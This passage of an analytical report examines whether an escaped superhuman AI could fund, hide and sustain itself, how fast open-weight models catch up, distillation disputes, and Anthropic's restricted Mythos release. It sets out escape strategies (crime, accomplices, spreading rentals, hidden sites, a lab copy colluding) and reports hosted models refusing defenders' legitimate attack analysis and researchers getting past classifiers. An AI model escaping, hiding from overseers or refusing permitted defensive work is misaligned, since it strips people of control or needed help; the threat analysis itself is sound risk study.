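The imagined system could also rent servers. In his 2024 essay, Rohlf suggests it could earn the money through freelance work, image generation and bug bounties. He thinks a single bounty of tens of thousands of dollars could pay for several months of computing. At current prices, $30,000 would rent an H100 server for about eight weeks.

A server's 48 agents would each have to earn about $11 a day to cover its rent of $526 a day. If they earned more, the system could rent more servers, so its reproduction number would depend on income divided by rent. Eleven dollars is little for a day of expert work, but the price of AI work depends on the competition. If customers could get equally good work from a lab's own models, the price would fall towards the cost of running them, leaving little profit. An escaped system could earn much more only while it was better than anything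 on sale.

A system could make more money through crime. Rohlf puts the average ransomware payment in 2024 at about $5 million, enough to rent 26 H100 servers for a year. North Korea's hackers stole an estimated $600 million to $1 billion in cryptocurrency in 2022, enough to rent roughly 3,100 to 5,200 servers for a year. A system would therefore have to steal as much as one of the world's most successful state hacking programmes did to rent a few thousand servers.

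Stealing and spending money leave records, however. Large thefts attract the police and security researchers, as Rohlf notes, and the system would have to pay for its rented computers every month. But he expects the threat of arrest to deter software much less than people, because "There is no cost you can extract from a large vector of numbers." Investigators can still freeze its accounts and cancel its rentals.

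Human accomplices could help with this by setting up companies, signing contracts and receiving deliveries. But accomplices can make mistakes, talk to the police or ask for more money, so they would pose the same kind of risk to the system that disgruntled employees pose to a lab. Dividing the rentals among many providers would also help. The survey of advertised H100 prices covered 34 providers. If the system spread 1,000 servers evenly among that many, each provider would see a customer with about 29 servers and a bill of $15,500 a day, and none would see the whole operation.

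A system that avoided providers would need its own building. The eight H100s in one server are rated at 5.6 kilowatts in total, and Epoch estimates that a data centre consumes about twice as much power as its chips. Running the server would therefore take about 11 kilowatts, as much as nine average American homes. A workshop could hide ten servers. A thousand would need 11 megawatts, and an electricity company would probably ask what the power was for.

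### The developer's much larger computers

Even a thousand servers would have far less computing power than the lab. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that in December 2025 OpenAI used the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s (with a 90% range of about 1.3 to 2.2 million) and Anthropic used about 1.2 million. A thousand H100 servers hold 8,000 chips, so OpenAI had more than 200 times as much computing power a year ago, and it planned to roughly triple its spending on computing in 2026.

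Sceptics can therefore argue that the lab would win any contest in which both sides ran the same model. The lab could run it on 200 times as much hardware as the escaped system, and use it to search for stolen servers and repair the flaws that system relied on. Rohlf expects that AI will generally help defenders far more than attackers.

The lab may not be able to trust its own copy of the model. The escaped model has aims that conflict with the lab's, and the copy still in the lab has the same weights. If the lab asked its copy to hunt for the escaped model, the copy might help the escaped model instead. A cautious lab would shut its copy down and use an older, weaker model, or accept the copy's help only after careful checks. Either choice gives up some of the lab's advantage. Other companies' models might be more trustworthy, but how much they would help depends on how far behind they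 are.

Karnofsky goes further and argues that AIs from many companies might cooperate against people, in which case a balance of power among companies would offer no protection. That is a large extra assumption. The agents in the July incident did cooperate, but they were all working on similar tasks inside one company and did not need to agree on what should happen to the world.

A clever system might have little reason to leave the lab. If it could fake its records as Karnofsky describes, it might use hundreds of times more hardware inside than it could outside, without paying for it. However, Vermes reports in *Top AI Models Showing Disturbing Behavior as They Become More Advanced* that METR's assessment of agents from early 2026 found they could not have hidden a large unauthorised deployment from an active investigation by the company.

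A system that expected the lab to find and retrain it might leave even if it would be much weaker outside. It could also stay in the lab while running a copy elsewhere, so a lab that finds an outside copy should search its own machines too.

### Shrinking and hiding

An escaped system short of hardware might try to make itself smaller. Rohlf points out that an AI can always accept less precision to make its resources last longer. But the model in this hypothetical case has already been halved in size, from 8 bits per weight to 4, and shrinking it much further would probably damage its abilities.

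It could instead distil some of its abilities into a small open-weight model. One H100 server running 48 agents at 50 tokens per second each would take about 48 days to write 10 billion tokens of examples. Training a 30-billion-parameter model on them would take four or five more days at the speed assumed above. The trained model could run on a single data-centre GPU, or possibly on the household devices in Anthropic's study.

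The cost is therefore manageable, but nobody knows how much of the system's ability a small model would retain. Ten billion tokens might be enough to teach it particular jobs, such as maintaining hijacked machines, but far too few to make it superhuman. The system would also have to make sure that the new model shared its aims, the same problem its developer faced. A small model with different aims could expose the whole operation.

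The system could also stop growing. To keep 20 servers running, it would only have to replace the machines it loses, which doesn't require a reproduction number above 1. It would send less traffic, pay smaller bills and give investigators fewer leads. It could then be harder to remove than a fast-growing worm, whose victims know that something is wrong.

Suppose the system divides those servers among ten separate sites, and investigators have a 5% chance of finding each one in any month. If the discoveries are independent, the chance that investigators find all ten in the same month is 0.05^10, or about 1 in 10 trillion, and the system can replace the few it loses. A shared weakness would make losing every site at once more likely, just as it makes a lab's layers of security more likely to fail together. If there is a 1% monthly chance that a payment record, an accomplice or a recognisable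 pattern of traffic exposes every site, the system has an 89% chance of surviving a year and about a 30% chance of surviving ten.

Those are good odds for the system, but its advantage would shrink while it hid. World AI computing capacity has been growing about 2.6-fold a year. At that rate, a system that kept the same 20 servers would have about one eighteenth of its original share after three years. Labs would also be training better models, some of which might help to find it. The system would have to improve itself faster than the labs improved their models, or use its head start for something decisive that needed little computing power.

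Karnofsky mentions biological weapons as one possibility. If a small group of superhuman researchers could secretly develop an unstoppable weapon, the system's ability to hide would be more frightening than its ability to grow. But such projects may need laboratories, suppliers and many failed experiments, which would give people more chances to notice. We can't tell which is true from the number of servers the system could use.

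### What "superhuman" assumes

The case for an unstoppable escape draws on measured facts at some steps and on assumed ability at others.

| Step | What people have measured | What superhuman ability has to supply |
|---|---|---|
| The weights get out | Transfer times and past security failures | A way past every layer of a well-defended lab |
| One copy runs outside | Memory needs and rental prices | Very little |
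| The copies multiply | Replication between weak machines, and break-ins without active defenders | Hijacking well-watched servers unnoticed |
| The system pays its way | Prices and criminals' income | Keeping its money and accomplices hidden |
| Removal fails | Slow clean-up of worms on neglected machines | Surviving a determined worldwide search |
| It gains decisive power | Nothing directly comparable | Nearly everything |

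The later steps in the chain depend more on the assumption that the system is superhuman. Almost anyone with the weights, a few hundred thousand dollars and some engineering skill could keep one copy running for a year. But no one has done anything like the last step, so arguments about it rest on what people imagine a superhuman system could do.

If "superhuman" means able to defeat any defence that people could mount, an escaped superhuman system is unstoppable by definition, and calling it unstoppable adds no information about the world. Here the word has a narrower meaning, which is better than the best human experts at the relevant tasks. A system with that much skill can still lose if it has too little money, time or equipment.

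A modern chess program beats every human when both start with the same pieces, which supports Yudkowsky's comparison. But the same program would lose to a good club player if it started with only a king and a few pawns. The imagined system would start with far less hardware than the lab, no legal property and no secure place to work, and it would have to be good enough to make up for all of that. People are confident about chess because humans have played thousands of games against computers, but there is no such record of contests with superhuman systems of this kind.

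AISI's results are limited evidence of how far ability can make up for a lack of resources. GPT-5.6 Sol never solved Zero Energy, while GPT-6 Astra solved it in every run it finished, so a modest difference between models decides the outcome on some tasks. GPT-6.2 Astra then did the same job for about two-fifths of the cost. If one such improvement were worth 2.5 times as much hardware, about six in a row would cancel out a 200-fold disadvantage. This is only an illustration, because prices do not measure hardware directly and the test had no defenders.

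A better test would pit a strong model against a weaker one on a network like Zero Energy. The strong model would attack with very little hardware, while the defenders would trust the weaker model and could run it on 200 times as much hardware. Researchers could then increase the difference in ability until the attacker began to survive. The result would not apply directly to a system better than every human, but it would replace part of the assumption with a measurement.

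## How fast rivals and open models catch up

A thief with stolen weights, or a system that has escaped, has an advantage only until other developers build something as good. Nobody knows how long that would take for a superhuman system. Most recent estimates put today's open-weight models two to ten months behind the best closed ones, and their developers got that close without stealing weights.

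### From two years to two months

The capability lag is the time between two models of about equal ability. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, counts back from the day an open-weight model's weights became public to the first publicly available closed model that scored at least as well. The last two rows of the table use Raschka's counts.

| Period | Closed model | Public since | Open-weight counterpart | Weights public | Time between |
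|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| History | GPT-3 (OpenAI) | May 2020 | BLOOM (BigScience) | July 2022 | 26 months |
| History | GPT-4 (OpenAI) | March 2023 | Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | July 2024 | 16 months |
| History | o1-preview (OpenAI) | September 2024 | R1 (DeepSeek) | January 2025 | 130 days |
| Current | Claude Fable 5.1 (Anthropic) | 1 September 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot) | 4 November 2026 | 64 days |

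GPT-3 and BLOOM are the least closely matched pair. BLOOM, which an international group of researchers trained, was about as large as GPT-3 but not clearly as good. EleutherAI's GPT-J had matched one of the smaller versions of GPT-3 a year before BLOOM, and LLaMA beat the full version in February 2023, 33 months after OpenAI described GPT-3.

OpenAI's o1 was the first reasoning model, trained to work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI kept the training method private and hid most of the reasoning from users. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, still published a model as good as the preview version of o1 130 days after the preview's release. By then, the full o1 had been out for 46 days.

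Moonshot, another Chinese company, opened Kimi K3.1 Pro to paying customers on 23 October 2026. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reports that the company put the weights on Hugging Face on 4 November. Customers could therefore use a model at Fable 5.1's level 52 days after Anthropic released Fable 5.1, and anyone could download one 12 days later.

The lag has fallen less smoothly than the four rows suggest. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, a web page that tracks 324 open models, puts the widest gap at 9.8 months, for DeepSeek's V3 in December 2024. *How far behind are open models?*, a study on the LessWrong forum, found that the gap was smallest around the time DeepSeek released R1, a month later. The two used different tests, but both results are plausible because a single release can cut the lag by months.

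Other leading companies catch up faster than open models do. In data from Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic both released models on 5 February 2026 that scored above 155 points on the ECI, the general index used in Zhou and Freeman's forecast about household devices. Google followed two weeks later and Meta in early April, so four American companies reached that level within nine weeks. The best open-weight models were still several points below it.

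### Current estimates of the lag

Raschka's scores come from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models, while Epoch AI uses its own index. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses Epoch's separate index of hacking ability. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested a single Chinese model for its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), from Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, compares models by the length of the tasks they can complete.

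| Source | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model on 3 December | 64 days at release |
| Raschka | Amazon Ergo, the best American one | 175 days at release |
| Epoch AI | Average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, overall ability | About 6 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, hacking | About 4 months |
| Barry | GLM-5.3, hacking | 6–7 months |
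| Mozilla | Length of tasks | 4.4 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Scores on public tests | 4–6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Scores on private tests | 8–10 months |

The most important difference in the table is probably the one between public and private tests. When a test is public, its questions can end up in a model's training data, and developers can tune their models to do well on it. In an example from CAISI's report, Z.ai, the Chinese company that made GLM-5.2, described the model's coding ability as between that of Claude Opus 4.7, which was then two months old, and Opus 4.8. But CAISI found GLM-5.2 significantly weaker than even Opus 4.6 on PortBench, an unpublished test in which a model rewrites a program in another programming language.

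| Test | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (public science questions) | 91% | 91% | 96% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (public programming tasks) | 75% | 87% | 81% |
| PortBench (unpublished programming tasks) | 42% | 61% | 78% |

The science questions are so easy for current models that they leave little room for a difference to show. GLM-5.2 would appear to have caught up with Opus 4.8 if judged on those questions alone.

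CAISI combines its test results using item response theory, a statistical method from school exams. The method uses the record of which models solved which tasks to estimate how hard each task is and how capable each model is. This puts old and new models on one scale even if they did not take all the same tests. The results depend on the choice of tests as much as an average would, but CAISI can include tests that no developer has seen. CAISI also ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers.

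Raschka's figures depend on the choice of index. On the one Raschka used, Kimi K3.1 Pro is level with Claude Fable 5.1. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) quotes another Artificial Analysis index, on which Kimi scored 55, ahead of Fable 5.1 at 53 and behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58. The lag also grows daily until the next good open release. Kimi's lag had reached 93 days by 3 December.

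Epoch AI estimates a four-month lag and an average gap of 8 points, which it compares to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Both figures can be right even though OpenAI released those two models eight and a half months apart. A much better closed model widens the gap in points on the day it is released, while the time lag grows only one day at a time. Epoch AI earlier estimated a lag of three months and a gap of 7 points, but the change is too small to infer much about the trend. The confidence interval for one model, Kimi K2.6, runs from 148 to 159, which is wider than the average gap, although an average over many models is more reliable.

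Mozilla's figure can be checked by hand. It finds that the best closed models can do tasks 1.74 times as long as the best open ones, and that the length closed models can manage doubles every 5.5 months. The lag is then

5.5 × log2(1.74) ≈ 4.4 months

Mozilla also finds that the length for open models doubles every 3.9 months. If both trends continued, open models would overtake closed ones in about 11 months. That is doubtful because each trend rests on few models, and a developer who learns from the leader's answers has less to learn from them as the gap closes.

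All these estimates measure the lag from a closed model's public release. Raschka points out that labs may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. If a lab tests a model for three months before releasing it, a measured lag of four months is actually seven.

### Counting forwards and backwards

Llama 3.1 405B is 16 months behind GPT-4 in the table of pairs, but Raschka puts it only 71 days behind closed models. Raschka counts from the release of the first closed model that was at least as good as the open one. Llama 3.1 405B came out 71 days after OpenAI released GPT-4o on 13 May 2024. Raschka's plot begins that month, so it would leave out any older closed model that was already as good, and the true gap may be longer.

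The 16 months are counted forward from a particular closed model to an open one that matched it, which usually gives a longer gap than counting back from the open model. For example, GPT-5 scored 150 on Epoch AI's index when it came out in August 2025. Apparently no open-weight model beat that until Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 in April 2026, more than eight months later. Counting back from Kimi K2.6 gives a gap of only five months, because Gemini 3 Pro had already passed 151.6 by then.

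What a thief gains by stealing a model depends on how long it will be before others have one as good. Only the forward count measures this, so the well-known figures of two to four months are somewhat too short for this purpose. Six months is a reasonable round number for a model that is already public, though it can be longer, as with GPT-5.

### How followers catch up

A lab that follows starts out knowing that an advance is possible, which the leader did not know. After o1, every lab knew that training a model to reason at length was worth the money.

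Published research often supplies the method as well. DeepSeek released R1's weights with a paper on how it had trained the model, so other developers did not have to repeat its experiments. People also take what they know to new jobs. Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix, two of the researchers behind LLaMA, left Meta in 2023 and helped to found Mistral, which released its first open-weight model that September (Lambert, *Open Language Models*, 2026). Rivals can learn in these ways without stealing anything, though some people have been accused of theft. In 2024 the US Justice Department charged a former Google engineer with taking AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies (Axios, *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*, 2026).

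Followers also need less computing power. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot used 5.8 × 10^24 operations to train Kimi K2.5 and that OpenAI used 6.6 × 10^25 to train GPT-5, about 11 times as many. Kimi K2.5 came out less than six months after GPT-5 and scored within two points of it. Epoch labels its GPT-5 figure speculative, but even if that figure is three times too high, Moonshot used only about a quarter as much computation as OpenAI.

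The cost of running a model of a given ability falls even faster. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) tracked the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games, and found that it fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, a version of OpenAI's o3 scored 75% on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for 0.04 cents a question.

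The price falls fastest just after a model first reaches a level of ability, at about 75-fold a year, and the rate slows to less than 5-fold a year after two years. If a job costs $1 million with the best model of the day, the same quality of work would cost about $280,000 six months later and $77,000 after a year at the average rate. At the initial 75-fold rate, it would cost about $115,000 after six months.

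These figures are the prices customers pay, and Roodman and Bye warn against reading them as exact. Nils Lehr, a reader of the article, objected that AI companies sell at a loss with investors' money, which would make part of the fall a subsidy. He may well be right, but a subsidy could hardly explain most of a 700-fold drop. A better reason for caution is that long, messy tasks may still be expensive even when answers to test questions are cheap, because people also pay for failed attempts and for checking the work.

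### Distillation and the dispute about it

*China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs bite* (AsiaOne, 2026), a Reuters investigation based on more than 300 Chinese documents, describes how researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University used distillation in 2024. They selected about 5,000 answers from o1, had a cheaper OpenAI model translate them, and used the resulting 10,750 examples in two languages to further train an Alibaba model. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that distillation is attractive because developers get repeated use out of one expensive query.

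Reuters found that distillation, or training one model on another's answers, has spread from university experiments to ordinary industrial use in China, with software to automate it. Distillation is not illegal, and developers elsewhere do it too, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict customers from using their models' answers to build competing models.

In September 2026 three American security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai, of breaking such terms. According to their *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), the companies extracted billions of tokens from American models and used resellers known as "transfer stations" to get around geographic restrictions. The agencies call distillation the core of these companies' development and recommend that American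 firms subtly alter the answers their models give to suspected distillers.

China's Ministry of Commerce replied the next day, in *Ministry of Commerce spokesperson responds to US cybersecurity advisory* (2026), that the accusations had no basis in fact or law. It called distillation a neutral technique that developers use everywhere, and accused the United States of double standards because American companies distil Chinese models extensively. Hsiao (2026) gives the second charge some support in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models*, reporting that prominent American developers now build products on Chinese open models. But the companies that publish those models invite people to build on them, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic forbid competitors to train on their models' answers.

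Accounts differ on how much of the catching up comes from distillation, which matters for the capability lag. An American official told Reuters that Washington thinks distillation is the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

The details in the agencies' document are weaker evidence than they look. It lists models that DeepSeek supposedly distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but two of them, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, came out in August and September 2025, months after R1's public release in January. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models, but the dates as written cannot be right.

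Their claim that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 is more plausible. Raschka dates Fable 5's public release to 9 June 2026, and Kimi K3 came out in July, so Moonshot would have had less than eight weeks to collect Fable 5's answers and train on them. That is possible because developers usually do this kind of training last. Yet Kimi K3 scored no better than a closed model from the spring. If the accusation is true, distillation quickly gave Moonshot some of Fable 5's skills but did not bring the whole model up to Fable 5's level. Reuters also reports that distillation cannot reproduce a leading model's full abilities.

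### What holds followers back

Chips are the most obvious obstacle for Chinese developers. The United States restricts sales of advanced chips to China and announced further restrictions in November 2026, but enforcement is imperfect. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, cites trade data suggesting that smugglers moved about $3 billion of chips to China through Malaysia. Distillation partly compensates for a shortage of chips, because the developer trains its model on answers that someone else's hardware produced.

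Keeping up with the frontier also costs more each year. According to Epoch AI, training costs rise 3.5-fold annually, and the largest AI data centres now approach a gigawatt of power. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. A follower can spend much less, as Kimi K2.5 shows, but its costs would still rise rapidly even if it spent only a tenth as much as the leaders each year.

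Labs also publish less than they used to, and some of what they know comes from having customers. *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), an essay in Nathan Lambert's newsletter Interconnects, suggests that closed labs may pull ahead by training their models directly on user feedback. A company that gives its weights away sees little of what people do with them. In another issue of Interconnects, Lambert describes open models as in "perpetual catch-up" because the best closed models keep making new kinds of work possible.

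Models that a lab keeps to itself are the hardest to copy. Outsiders can't distil a model they can't query, and rivals may not know what it can do. The research model behind the Hugging Face break-in was kept private in this way. A superhuman system might well be too, and then the lag measured on public models would be a poor guide to how soon others would have one.

### Having the weights and using them

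Anyone can download an open model, but few people can run the largest ones. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as "3T-class", which means about 3 trillion parameters. At 4 bits each, these take up 1.5 terabytes. Running a copy requires either three H100 servers, which together rent for about $1,600 a day at October's prices, or one B300 server, which rents for about $2,100.

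Most people will pay a company to run the model rather than run it themselves. Moonshot charges $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, half the price of Claude Opus 5.5. A company that runs the model for customers can refuse one or report a crime, but it has no control over someone who has loaded the weights onto rented servers.

Private users can also remove a model's safeguards, and GLM-5.2's were patchy to begin with. In CAISI's tests, it refused most openly malicious requests but none of ten tasks that involved building a working attack on software.

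A developer has more influence over what the model learns in the first place. Moonshot removed hacking material from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training before releasing the weights, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026). This lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model had scored 33%, so the public still got a model much better at hacking than the one it had before.

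Models that do well on tests don't always do useful work. In November 2026, Epoch AI gave six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, real tasks from its staff's work, and none met the standard it expects of an employee. An attacker with a new open-weight model would face some of the same difficulty. Other people will therefore take at least as long as the capability lag to do what the leading models can do, and they may take much longer to do it at scale.

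### What a theft gains in time

If others take six months to match a newly released model, a thief who takes its weights on the day of release gets at most a six-month advantage over them. If the thief takes the weights two months after release and needs two weeks to get them running, the advantage shrinks to three and a half months. Stealing the model three months before release could give an advantage of up to nine months. A thief who works for another leading lab might gain only a few weeks over that lab's own next model.

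All of this assumes that the thief, or the escaped system, stands still. If it keeps improving, the result depends on how fast it improves compared with everyone else. Let s be its rate of progress as a fraction of theirs. With a lag of six months, its lead over the followers after t months is

lead = 6 + (s − 1) × t

| Rate of progress | Lead at the start | After 6 months | After 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
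| None | 6 months | 0 | 6 months behind |
| Half as fast as the followers | 6 months | 3 months | 0 |
| As fast | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months |
| Twice as fast | 6 months | 12 months | 18 months |

A lab whose weights are stolen still has its own copy and keeps improving it. A thief who only matches the general rate of progress therefore never gets ahead of the lab.

Even matching that rate would be hard. The leading labs spend billions of dollars a quarter on computing, and the escaped system in the hypothetical case had less than 0.5% of one lab's hardware. It would have to make up the difference with better research. An AI that could do this would be the exception to the six-month limit, and its lead might widen as each improvement helped it find the next.

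The other exception is a system that stops its competitors from catching up, for instance by sabotaging their training runs, or that does something irreversible before they can. A six-month lag limits how long a stolen model stays ahead, but it offers little protection against damage that takes days. At the rates from Palisade's experiments, a replicating model would run out of vulnerable machines within two days. Even a slow replicator on household devices could reach two million of them in about two months.

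If rivals catch up quickly, good security at one lab can achieve only so much, because another developer may publish the weights of an equally capable model six months later.

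## Restricting or widening access: the case of Claude Mythos Preview

If rivals can match any model's abilities within months, a developer that holds back a dangerous model can only delay the danger. Anthropic held back Claude Mythos Preview, then its best model at hacking, in April 2026. The next eight months provide some of the best evidence on whether such a delay is worthwhile.

### A limited release

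On 7 April Anthropic announced that it had no plans to make Mythos Preview generally available. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model was better than all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting software flaws. In a few weeks it had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Another was in a line of video-software code that automated tests had run five million times.

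Project Glasswing gave defenders the model first. The eleven launch partners included Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It offered up to $100 million in free use and donated $4 million to open-source security groups. Anthropic expected other developers to have similar abilities before long and wanted people to fix software flaws before then. Willison (2026) accepted the restriction in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*.

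Nine weeks later, on 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5 was available to the public, and its classifiers (smaller AI systems that check requests and answers) block anything that looks like dangerous hacking. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and only a few Glasswing partners could use it.

### The order of 12 June

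Fable 5 was public for three days. On 12 June, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export either model to any foreign person, inside or outside the United States (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). The requirement covered Anthropic's foreign employees too. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

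People sometimes describe this as a ban on Mythos, but the order did not affect Mythos Preview.

| Model | First available | Who could use it | Did the order cover it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7 April | Glasswing partners and other selected organisations | No |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9 June | Anyone, with strong safeguards | Yes |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 9 June | A small number of Glasswing partners | Yes |
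| Anthropic's other models | Earlier | Anyone, for those on general release | No |

According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), a report from Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, set off the order. Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws despite the safeguards. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, said Anthropic's chief executive had declined a White House request to fix the model or withdraw it (SiliconANGLE, 2026). The Council on Foreign Relations calls the cause "hotly debated" and mentions a rival account, in which Anthropic had shared a powerful version with a South Korean telecommunications company without the White House's permission.

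In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic objected that a narrow gap in a model's safeguards did not justify recalling it, and that the same standard would stop nearly every new release in the industry. But it agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe models through a fair and transparent process set out in law.

On 26 June the government let a set of American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day with a new classifier. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that this classifier blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time but also blocks harmless coding requests more often.

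Anthropic has the stronger argument about the specific finding. It tested eight other models, and all of them could produce the one working attack that Fable 5 had written for Amazon's researchers. They included Claude Haiku 4.5, a small older model, and Kimi K2.7, from China's Moonshot. The order left all eight available. But Anthropic ran these tests itself, after the order, and only the safeguards kept Fable 5's users from the hacking ability of Mythos 5. An official who heard on a Friday that those safeguards had a hole could reasonably have wanted to stop access first and investigate afterwards.

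### How long the head start lasted

At the end of June, Anthropic still ranked Mythos 5 above every other model at finding and exploiting flaws. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, in use by September, beat the UK AI Security Institute's hardest test network. Mythos Preview's landmark result in April had been on a small, weakly defended network. So at least one rival had probably passed Mythos Preview within five months.

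Open-weight models took longer, and their date is less certain. CAISI's estimate of a four-month lag in hacking put GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in mid-June, at roughly the level of February's leading models, before Mythos Preview. If the estimated lags of four to seven months also apply to Mythos Preview, open-weight models would have matched it between early August and early November. This range is projected from other models rather than based on a test. It may be too early, because measuring how long open-weight models take to match a particular closed model usually gives a longer lag.

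Glasswing's partners therefore had perhaps four to seven months to look for flaws with a better tool than anyone could download. The lead over other closed labs was probably shorter, but those labs could at least monitor how customers used their models.

### Irreversible release

The best argument for restricting access is that the developer can change its decision later. Whether or not the June order was wise, Anthropic needed only one evening to withdraw a model used all over the world, and it restored the model 19 days later. Meta could not do the same with LLaMA. If Fable 5's weights had been public, the order would have accomplished almost nothing.

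Fable 5's safeguards also depend on Anthropic running the model. Opponents of open models fear that safeguards "evaporate once the weights are public", as Just Security puts it. This is true of classifiers, which are separate programs that anyone with the weights could leave out. Training a model to refuse is harder to undo, but people can do it by retraining an open-weight model.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues more broadly that governments should keep advanced chips and the weights of the most capable models away from terrorists and other rogue actors, much as they control the materials for weapons of mass destruction. The comparison is apt in that losing control of either can be irreversible. It is weaker on detection, because enriched uranium is hard to make and gives off radiation, while model weights are easy to copy and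 give off none.

Recent attacks give the argument some support. On 24 November the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" in attacks since September, as attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or with illegally resold access to other models (CyberScoop). Resold access lets criminals get past the controls on hosted models too. The centre found that the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent but otherwise not new, and it thought good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them. The attacks show real misuse, but not yet the disaster that would justify the strictest controls.

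### What defenders can do with the time

Supporters of delay often add that an attacker needs only one way in, while a defender has to close them all. Suppose a company's software has 20 serious flaws, and both sides use tools that are equally likely to find each flaw, independently of what the other side finds. The defender goes first and fixes everything it finds. If the tools find 50% of flaws, the attacker still has a 99.7% chance of finding at least one that remains. If they find 90%, the chance is 85%, and at 99% it is 18%. Better tools on both sides therefore help the defender much only once they find almost every flaw.

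In practice the two sides' discoveries would not be independent. If an attacker runs the same model that the defender ran six months earlier, the model will tend to find flaws the defender has already fixed. This is a good reason to let defenders go first, as Glasswing did.

The attacker's advantage also shrinks after the break-in, because each further action gives the defender another chance to notice the intrusion. Hugging Face caught its intruders when its monitoring software linked several warning signs, but the first two companies that Claude broke into during Anthropic's tests noticed nothing.

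Finding a flaw doesn't protect anyone until someone writes a patch and the owners of the affected machines install it. If half of the remaining vulnerable machines get the patch every h months, the share still vulnerable after t months is

2^(−t/h)

| Time for half to install the patch | Vulnerable after 3 months | After 6 months | After 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 13% | 1.6% | 0.02% |
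| 6 months | 71% | 50% | 25% |
| 18 months | 89% | 79% | 63% |

The bottom row matches the slow decline of Conficker infections in the median country, so it is a fair guess for machines that nobody maintains. A six-month delay would nearly solve the problem for companies in the top row but barely reduce it for those in the bottom row. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang have this worry about critical infrastructure, where operators may leave old software unpatched for years.

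Users also can't install a patch until someone has written it. Project Glasswing has had some success with this: by the April announcement, developers had fixed the OpenBSD flaw, the video software and several flaws in Linux. But Anthropic had found thousands of other flaws, and many still had no fix. It gave open-source groups $4 million, which is small next to the $100 million in credits for a tool that can find flaws faster than volunteers can deal with them. However, organisations can also use the credits to write patches.

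### Hugging Face's Chinese model

The best example supporting wider access came a month after the June order, when Hugging Face's staff investigated the July break-in. They first sent the attackers' commands to leading American models, which *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* identifies as Claude Opus and Fable. The models refused to analyse the commands because their safeguards could not tell someone studying an attack from someone carrying one out.

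The staff then ran the open-weight GLM-5.2 on their own hardware. Hugging Face says this let them do in hours what would usually take days. Running it locally also kept the stolen passwords in the logs on the company's systems, which would have been an advantage even if the American models had done the work.

Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, told Fortune that a company under attack needs tools that won't refuse to examine malicious code. "Defenders need the same capabilities," he said, and he called open source the fastest way to get them to everyone, including small companies (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*). Sacks, who had given the White House's side of the Fable 5 dispute in June, complained that guardrails had "impaired defensive security". According to Platformer, however, the administration had forced American companies to limit their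 models' hacking abilities as a condition of release.

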